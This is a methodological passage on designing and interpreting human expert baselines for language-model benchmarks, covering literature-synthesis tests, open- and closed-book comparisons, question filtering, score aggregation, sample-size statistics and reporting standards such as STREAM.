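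Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, tested chatbots on background questions from 25 reviews for a US government health agency. One question was what happens to patients whose compressed spinal cord goes untreated. Review specialists working with subject experts had answered the questions without AI. The chatbots were already old when the results appeared. They included ChatGPT with version 3 of its model, Claude 2, and Bard, which Google has since replaced with Gemini.

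Two raters scored each chatbot answer from 1 to 5 for its structure and for how well it matched the published answer. At least five answers scored 1 for matching, but four of these scored 4 or more for structure. The raters found few factual errors, though they often couldn't verify the citations. They sometimes disagreed about an answer's quality. For a question on care for adult survivors of childhood cancer, one rater found the chatbot's answer quite helpful and more useful than the review's, while the other called it very unclear.

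A poor match doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. Hempel and colleagues also recorded valid points in the chatbots' answers that the reviews lacked, such as the cost of different syphilis tests. But the chatbots tended to give general background where the reviews answered the specific question, and well-organised background can easily look like a good answer to someone who doesn't know what the studies found. Checking was also slow, usually taking the raters between 10 minutes and an hour for each answer.

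### Reviews written by OpenScholar and by scientists

Early tests of literature agents used multiple choice to avoid the difficulty of marking long answers. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes PaperQA, which searches for papers, gathers evidence from them and searches again if it doesn't have enough. Its developers tested it on LitQA, a set of 50 multiple-choice questions. PaperQA2, the 2024 successor that also appeared in the ChemBench comparison, used GPT-4o to select and summarise passages and write the answer. Later researchers considered multiple choice too simple and wanted a test closer to a real literature review.

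*OpenScholar* (2024) introduced a new system and a benchmark of this kind. The system searches a large collection of open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises it and searches again for missing information. For part of the benchmark, scientists wrote 108 questions and answered them with citations. These scientists were doctoral students or had doctorates, and they had more than three years' experience in the field and several first-author papers. They could use Google or an academic search engine but no language models. Writing each question and answer took 56 minutes on average.

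These open-book conditions are strong in one respect, because the scientists chose questions in their own fields. But they had little time, and someone writing a review article would normally spend days or weeks on the reading alone.

According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* reports 70% for another version. The two versions' answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts', and the researchers attribute most of OpenScholar's advantage to its answers' greater breadth and depth.

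The graders' preference for OpenScholar is hard to interpret because its answers were longer. For a reader who wants a broad overview, the longer answers were more useful because they covered more papers. But the experts might have covered just as much with another hour. When McDuff and colleagues compared lists of diagnoses, they cut the model's lists to the length of the physicians'. Limiting OpenScholar to 424 words would have similarly tested whether graders preferred its judgement or just the extra material.

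Citations provide better evidence. The university reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as the experts, while GPT-4o by itself fabricated 78–90% of its citations. Access to papers clearly made a large difference. However, the benchmark's citation score measures whether the cited passage supports the sentence, not whether the study was sound, so a sentence that accurately reports a badly run trial gets full marks.

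Another part of the benchmark comes closer to measuring correctness, with 100 computer science questions that each have a list of points a good answer should contain. Expert annotators made the lists by searching the web, then saw answers from four AI services and could revise them. These points determine 60% of the mark, and general qualities such as length and citations determine the rest. A small Llama model scored 41.9% from memory, 46.7% with retrieved passages and 51.1% as part of the full OpenScholar system, which also used extra training. Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026) reports that OpenScholar led in correctness by 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2.

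Even these marks depend on the expert who wrote the list. For ten questions, two annotators each wrote a list, and the researchers compared the scores that the four AI services received under the two lists. With the general qualities left out, the correlation was about 0.6, so the services would often have ranked differently if someone else had written the list.

The 108 questions that experts answered are separate from the 100 that have a list of required points, so the experts' answers were never marked against such a list. The results therefore support the claim that graders like OpenScholar's answers at least as much as those of scientists who had under an hour, but they can't show which answers are more correct. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers say such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

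### A specialist library and the open web

Physicists have spent four decades trying to explain why certain copper compounds conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Their experiments often seem to contradict each other, so the field is a demanding test of the ability to combine findings. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues had 12 experts write 67 questions about the field and built a library of 1,726 experimental papers, mostly from the references of review articles that the experts recommended.

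Six AI systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini could search the web, while Google's NotebookLM and a system built for the study worked from the library. The experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, giving each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence.

NotebookLM did best on balance, completeness and evidence. Its library was useful partly because the web systems often cited popular articles or speculative papers without any warning. But NotebookLM was also instructed to prefer experimental results and summarise the main points of view, which the graders were looking for, so some of its lead may come from those instructions. The custom system used the same library and did worse, so access to the right papers doesn't fully explain NotebookLM's results.

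One question asked for the evidence that these materials have a quantum critical point, a change between two states of matter that would occur at absolute zero. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few of them. The systems mostly found papers with similar wording, and some of the studies they missed were in the library but didn't use the phrase "quantum critical point". An expert would know that a particular peak in a measurement is relevant even if the paper doesn't use the phrase.

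The systems also had trouble with outdated evidence. When asked how electrons pair up in one family of these materials, they cited early experiments and ignored later papers that had revised the conclusion, even though the library included them. A synthesis that treats the early and later findings as equally good evidence misrepresents the state of the field, even if it quotes every paper accurately.

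The experts concluded that the systems fell well short of their own standard. Their judgement is credible because they know the literature, but the gap wasn't measured, since no physicist answered the questions under the same conditions for the others to grade blind. One expert working alone might have missed several of the ten lines of evidence. Guo and colleagues also point out that the systems date from late 2024 and that newer ones handle text better.

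### Syntheses with a checkable answer

Researchers can avoid relying on graders' opinions by asking for numbers. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEEPSYNTH, a set of 120 tasks based mainly on official data from 67 countries. One task is to find which countries outside ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had by 2023 recovered to at least 95% of their 2019 visitor numbers to Singapore, and whether people mainly came for business or tourism. Solving a task takes about four web pages and seven or eight steps on average. Sixteen experts created the tasks, spending about 5.5 hours on each.

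A second person then answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two answers were the same. This makes the answer key much more reliable than one reader's opinion. But because every question they disagreed on was removed, the human score on the finished test is automatically 100%, so there is no fair human score to compare with the models' scores.

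The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of required values that a model got right with the share of the values it gave that were right.

| System | Tools | F1 | Tasks with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 3.5 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 in the OWL agent system | Web and code | 5.4 | 1.7% |
| o3 | None | 3.3 | 0% |
| o3-deep-research | Web and code | 9.0 | 2.5% |
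| GPT-5.2-Pro | None | 8.7 | 6.3% |

Tools helped, but the best agent completed only three of the 120 tasks perfectly. GPT-5.2-Pro, tested in February 2026, did almost as well from memory as o3-deep-research did with the web, so later models with good tools might score considerably higher. Search alone may not be enough, though. In a separate test on 40 tasks that required models to write out each step, GPT-5.2 with web search scored 16.7, slightly below GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 without search.

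Paul and colleagues examined 32 of the OWL agent's failures and found that it had looked in the wrong place in 15 and drawn the wrong conclusion from the right information in 16. Planning was also a problem, since another agent based on GPT-4.1 perfectly solved 2.5% of tasks unaided and 10% when the researchers supplied the steps but none of the intermediate answers.

These scores measure correctness better than any grader's preference could, but the tasks leave out much of what makes synthesis hard. DEEPSYNTH excluded sources that contradicted other verified references, so nobody had to decide which of two conflicting studies to believe. The tasks also didn't require anyone to judge whether a trial was well run. Adding those decisions would make the tasks more like a systematic review, but two experts would then agree less often and fewer tasks would have a clear answer.

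The agents were also inconsistent. When the GPT-4.1 agent attempted a smaller set of tasks five times each, it produced at least one acceptable answer on about a quarter of them. The most common of the five answers was right on only 5% of the tasks, so someone without the answer key would usually have been unable to tell which attempt was right.

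## How to build a pair of baselines, and what distorts them

The conservation specialists never answered from memory, and no chemist on ChemBench answered the same question both with and without tools. A hypothetical hospital study shows how to collect all the scores together. The hospital wants to know whether a chatbot could answer the drug-interaction questions that its doctors now send to the pharmacists.

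### The procedure

1. The hospital states the claim it wants to test. "The chatbot is as good as our pharmacists" is too vague. A testable version is that, on new questions from the hospital's doctors, the chatbot without search scores no more than 3 points below pharmacists who have ten minutes and their usual references.
2. It matches people to questions. Pharmacists who handle such questions every week take the test, and the cancer pharmacist gets the ones about chemotherapy. Nobody answers a question they helped to write.
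3. Each pharmacist answers from memory and says how sure they are. These ratings help to separate knowledge from lucky guesses.
4. The pharmacists then get their sources, ideally the ones they use at work, with a time limit that proved long enough in a small pilot.
5. They answer the same questions again, without knowing which of their first answers were right. On a few questions they answer again without sources, because some answers change anyway.
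6. Software logs the time spent on each question, the searches and the pages opened. If a pharmacist gets a question wrong, the log shows whether they never found the right page or found it and misread it. These are failures of f and u in the accounting formula.
7. The chatbot answers the same questions with search off and then, in a new conversation, with access to the same references. Graders mark all the answers by the same rules, without knowing who or what wrote them.

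The hospital's claim depends on only two of the four scores, the chatbot's without search and the pharmacists' with references. The other two help explain the result. If the chatbot falls short, its open-book score shows whether giving it the references would close the gap. The pharmacists' closed-book score shows how much of their lead comes from those references.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance, offers a template sentence for the first step. The sentence states the population, task, comparison and effect size, then adds that any broader claim needs more evidence. If researchers can't fit a claim into that form, it probably goes further than their data.

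Asking people the same questions also means letting them see the details they need to answer. V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues tested people on 96 of its questions with only two answer options, accuracy was 60.6% in the easiest viewing condition, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The details may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

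### When random assignment is better

Testing each person twice, first closed-book and then open-book, keeps a strong group from being mistaken for a useful source. But people tend to stick to their first answers, as in McDuff's experiment, and the closed-book round gives them extra time to think.

Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to work either from memory or with sources, so that nobody has an earlier answer to defend, but the result is less precise. Suppose 20 pharmacists take part and their skill varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten in each group, chance differences in skill between the groups leave the gain from access uncertain by about 9 points either way, however many questions the pharmacists answer. If all 20 answer both ways, differences in skill cancel out. If the gain varies between pharmacists with a standard deviation of 4 points,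 that variation leaves an uncertainty of less than 2 points either way.

A good compromise is for half of the pharmacists to use sources on one half of the questions and the rest to use them on the other half. Every question then gets answers in both conditions, and no one sees the same question twice. This design would also have suited ChemBench. Kang and colleagues used it with four viewing conditions, which they balanced using 96 versions of the session.

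Assigning each person to only one condition makes most sense when a task is too long to repeat or teaches people something as they do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attended a laboratory for eight weeks, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and language models. A novice who repeated the eight weeks under the other condition would still remember what they had learned the first time.

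Problems during the study can still distort a randomized comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the comparison group may use a language model without permission, that teammates may share what they learn, and that a company may update its model partway through. Researchers can monitor which tools people use, keep to one version of the model, and assign whole teams to the same group when the members work together.

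### Experts outside their narrow field

Experts usually score lower on questions from a neighbouring field, which makes the model look better by comparison. Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) were surprised by how narrow expertise can be when they built *SFBench*, a test of whether scientific claims are achievable with current knowledge and technology. They had ten materials scientists write 197 claims and rate them on a five-point scale. One claim was that researchers had made a superconductor from an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum. The scientists rated it "extremely unlikely" because so many magnetic atoms would normally destroy superconductivity.

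Costello and colleagues expected a superconductor specialist to be unreliable on aerospace alloys, so they recruited at least two experts in each of four subfields. But the experts wrote claims so close to their own work that others in the same subfield often lacked the knowledge to judge them confidently. The researchers then asked for claims that another expert in the subfield could reasonably assess.

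Two experts' ratings of the same claims agreed only moderately at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the experts disagreed on whether a claim was feasible, its author revised the wording or the rating, and the second expert rated it again. Kappa then rose to 0.74. The initial 0.56 is closer to how well one expert can judge another's claims, because the 0.74 partly reflects the chance to fix disagreements.

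The simplest remedy is to have experts rate their familiarity with each question before they answer. Researchers can then report the experts' score on familiar questions separately and compare it with the model's score on the same questions. The ratings must come first because an expert who has just struggled with a question is likely to decide it was outside their field.

### Time, pay and preparation

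A short time limit usually lowers the open-book score more than the closed-book score, because searching takes much longer than remembering. This makes both the human baseline and the access gain too low. Poor motivation probably has a similar effect, since a bored participant can easily skip a second search.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example of better conditions. Fifteen experts have eight hours to take the test, a limit based on a pilot with three other people. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. Afterwards, 14 of them rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. People may exaggerate their effort, so researchers should check these ratings against the time log.

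*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how well a person or model plans AI experiments and learns from the results. A separate coding agent carries out the experiments, so programming skill matters less. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it, knowing only roughly what the task would be. They then worked with the same coding agent and the same budgets as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

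Claude Opus 5.5 still beat this baseline, which needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach a given score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The objection that the experts were rushed or unprepared is much weaker here than in many other comparisons.

The experts and the model had equal budgets for computing and time, but an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the model might do considerably better if it could spend as much money as the experts. Researchers usually can't give both sides the same time, tools and budget, so they have to say which of these they are keeping equal.

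### Answers already online

When a test's answers are online, people's open-book scores rise. The model's score can rise too, even closed-book if the answers were in its training data, so the capability gap could widen or narrow.

Microsoft's ban on searching prevented such leakage among the physicians, but it also ruled out an open-book baseline. New questions are a better solution. The SFBench experts wrote their claims from scratch for this reason, but they adapted some from recent papers, which gives an advantage to anyone who finds the right paper. TasteVal has stricter rules: solutions must not exist online, and a slightly changed solution to a similar problem must not earn a high score. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks secret, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking it.

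When researchers have to use published cases, they can block the original article and check the log for anyone who reached a copy. If someone did, it is safest to drop that question for everyone, including the model. Dropping only the answers of people who found the article would remove mostly correct answers, and perhaps those of the best searchers.

### AI summaries in search results

Many researchers let people use a search engine but not a language model. The ban on language models has become hard to enforce because Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that about 18% of Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 produced one. Longer searches and searches phrased as questions were more likely to do so, and a benchmark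 question typed into Google is often both. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), 57% of 500 ordinary Reddit post titles produced a summary.

When people rely on the summary, their baseline becomes more like a model's score, whether the summary is right or wrong. This tends to hide real differences between people and models.

Participants sometimes misreport whether they saw an AI summary, so asking them isn't enough. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% gave an answer that didn't match the page they had been looking at. A log of opened pages can also miss a summary, because a participant may read the answer on the results page and open nothing. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% without one, and clicked on the summary's own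 sources in 1%.

The most reliable remedy is to block the summaries. In the eight-week biology trial, participants used laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. For the internet-only group, firewalls blocked AI summaries and all known language model tools but left search engines, databases and online textbooks available. Recording participants' screens would be cheaper and would at least let researchers see which answers came after a summary.

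Researchers could also reasonably leave AI search summaries on, because most professionals now see them at work. The score then measures how well people do with current search tools, which a hospital might care about. But the score partly reflects the model that writes the summaries, so researchers shouldn't present it as what people can do by themselves.

### Filtered questions

Filters that remove questions models can answer, like those on K-BrowseComp and AGORA, can create a gap between experts and models where none existed. Suppose a model and a group of experts would each get 70% of 1,000 questions right, with no tendency to miss the same ones. If researchers keep only the 300 questions the model missed, the model scores 0% and the experts still score about 70%. A newer model that also gets 70% on the full set, but misses half of those 300 questions, scores 50%. The experts then seem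 to lead it by 20 points, although the two were equal on the full set.

SFBench's instructions include a filter of this kind. The experts practised on a language model while learning to write claims, and a good claim was one that was hard for models but that experts agreed on. Both criteria favour the experts. Costello and colleagues report that GPT-5 and two earlier models fell short of the experts' level of agreement. The models also had no web search, while the experts could consult papers, databases and simulations when writing their claims. The result therefore doesn't show that models are worse at judging scientific claims in general.

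Selecting questions that people get wrong can also distort the access gain. GPQA is a set of science questions on which web search helps little. Experts would probably gain little from search on such a set, even if search is useful in their daily work.

Researchers can measure a filter's effect by setting aside a random sample of questions before they apply it. If people and models answer both the sample and the filtered set, researchers can compare the gap between human and model scores on each set to see how much the filter changes it.

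### One score from several experts

After the experts have answered, researchers have to decide how to combine the results. This choice can affect the baseline more than access to sources does. In the next table, five experts each have a 70% chance of answering any of 45 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| Human baseline | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five experts | 70% |
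| Best of the five | about 78% |
| Majority vote (at least three right) | 84% |
| At least one of the five right | 99.8% |

These five experts are equally skilled, so the best score among them is due to luck. Real experts differ in skill, but the top score in a small group nearly always includes some luck. Real experts also tend to miss the same hard questions, so taking a vote would usually help less than it does in the table. On yes-or-no questions that most experts get wrong, a vote would even lower the score.

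Averaging experts' scores suits a claim about a typical professional, while a vote among experts suits a claim about a committee. The model's runs should be combined in the same way as the human results. If the human score is the best of five people, it should be compared with the model's best of five runs, and a vote among experts should be compared with a vote among runs. TasteVal compares the best human attempt at each task with a model's average over six runs, which favours the people and makes Opus 5.5's lead more impressive. Publishing every expert's score would let readers calculate the other versions.

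### How many questions are enough

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If the score is p on n questions, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 95% on 45 questions, about what the conservation specialists achieved, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the interval extends about 6.4 points either way.

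That interval runs from 88.6% to 101.4%, but a score can't exceed 100%. The simple formula works badly for small tests and for scores close to 0% or 100%, and it gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. In simulations with 100 questions in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. *Position* recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. For a score of 95% on 45 questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 98.5%.

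A test this small can't distinguish two very good scores. Suppose the experts' true score is 95% and the model's is 98%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each side answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.02) / 0.03² ≈ 585

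This is 13 times the size of the conservation test. Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect, and about 80 per side are enough to tell 60% from 80%. Showing that two scores are nearly equal is harder. If the pharmacists and the chatbot in the hospital example both had a true score of 95%, the hospital would need about 830 questions per side for an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot is no more than 3 points worse.

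### How pairing helps

The calculation changes if the experts and the model answer the same questions and researchers compare their answers one by one. The comparison then depends only on how often one side is right and the other is wrong. The table again assumes that the experts' true score is 95% and the model's is 98%.

| Only the model is right | Only the expert is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
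| 3.0% | 0% | about 254 |
| 4.0% | 1.0% | about 428 |
| 4.9% | 1.9% | about 585 |

In the top row, the model misses only questions that the expert also misses. In the bottom row, their mistakes are unrelated, so comparing them answer by answer doesn't make the result more precise. The expert and the model can still answer the same 585 questions, which means the researchers write half as many as they would for two separate sets.

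Miller recommends pairing scores by question whenever possible, because different models tend to find the same questions hard. But on BrainBench and *Humanity's First Exam*, people and models often found different questions hard, so pairing may do little to make the estimate of the capability gap more precise.

Pairing the answers narrows the margin of error much more for the access gain, where the same person answers twice. With 37 cases gained and 12 lost in McDuff's search arm, the gain of 8.3 points has a margin of about 4.4 points either way. Treating the two rounds as unrelated would widen that margin to 7.8 points.

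### Many answers to few questions

Collecting more answers to each question doesn't make up for having too few questions. Six specialists answering 45 questions produce 270 answers, and putting 270 into the simple formula gives a margin of only 2.6 points. That margin is too small because answers to the same question aren't independent. If a question is badly worded, all six specialists may get it wrong for the same reason, so their six errors are mostly evidence about that one question.

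The effective number of independent answers is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people who answer each question and r is the correlation between different people's answers to the same question. With r at 0.5, the 270 answers are equivalent to 77 independent ones, and the margin is 4.9 points. With r at 1, they are equivalent to 45, so the extra five specialists add no precision.

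The same problem arises when several questions share a passage or a patient. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. When several people answer each question, the simplest remedy is to average their scores on each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026) is a standalone software library for such comparisons, and all of its methods are decades old. For small tests with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected formula gives confidence intervals that are too narrow, and they prefer Bayesian methods.

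One person's answers are also correlated, because a strong expert does well throughout. If experts' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, a baseline from five of them is uncertain by about 7 points either way, even with thousands of questions. Only recruiting more experts would reduce this uncertainty, so a claim about hospital pharmacists in general needs enough pharmacists as well as enough questions.

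### What researchers report

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, draws on advice from 23 experts in government, academia, AI companies and civil society. A report that includes a human baseline must at least state how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how the developers motivated participants and how long a typical question actually took.

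Reports should give the uncertainty of the human score, justify the choice of average or maximum, and mention any differences between the human test and the model's. A company that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, for example by asking a panel of biosecurity experts to decide beforehand which scores would be worrying.

STREAM warns that poor conditions for the human participants can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose virologists score 40% when they are rushed and have no databases, but would score 65% under good conditions. A model that scores 50% would seem to outperform the experts, even though it falls well short of what they can do under good conditions. A company might then restrict the model unnecessarily. In an advertisement for a medical chatbot, the same mistake would make the product look more useful than it is. An inflated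 baseline makes a model look less capable than it is, which could hide a real danger.

The standard covers only reporting, so a company could get full credit for honestly describing a badly run test, though readers could at least see the problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

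Academic papers often leave out basic information too. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language research conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long model-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 details that other researchers would need to repeat the work. They expected most papers to report 15 or 16 of these, but the median paper reported seven.

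| Detail | Share of the 284 papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of people judging | 77% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| A power calculation for the sample size | 0% |

Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, so actual reporting is probably worse than they found. They looked at reporting on people who judged models' work rather than taking the same test, but readers need much the same information about a human baseline. Reporting on human baselines seems no better. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues reviewed, 28% gave a human score without saying how many people took part, and only one mentioned a time limit.

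### Testing people together with the model

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that comparing people with models is the wrong priority, because such contests encourage companies to build replacements for workers. They want more tests of how much people can achieve with AI, which would reward models for asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. They cite research in which improving a model's own accuracy could make the team of person and model less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

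Testing teams is expensive because every test needs people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest cheap tests of the model alone for routine screening, simulated users for early development, and real participants when a system is close to release. They would keep the model-only tests because these measure something different from team tests.

The pair of baselines is still necessary for judging a team, because the team's score alone doesn't show whether the assistant is useful. In the hospital example, pharmacists with the chatbot might score 90%. If they score 88% with their references alone, the chatbot adds very little. If the chatbot scores 95% by itself, the pharmacists are overruling it too often.

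*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had ordinary internet access with novices who also had language models. Across several biology benchmarks, the internet-only group got about 5% of answers right and the group with models got more than 17%, after statistical adjustment. On one test about human pathogens, the internet-only group scored 10.4% and the group with models scored 41.3%. On a long-form virology test, however, the group with models scored slightly lower, at 53.4% against 58.2%.
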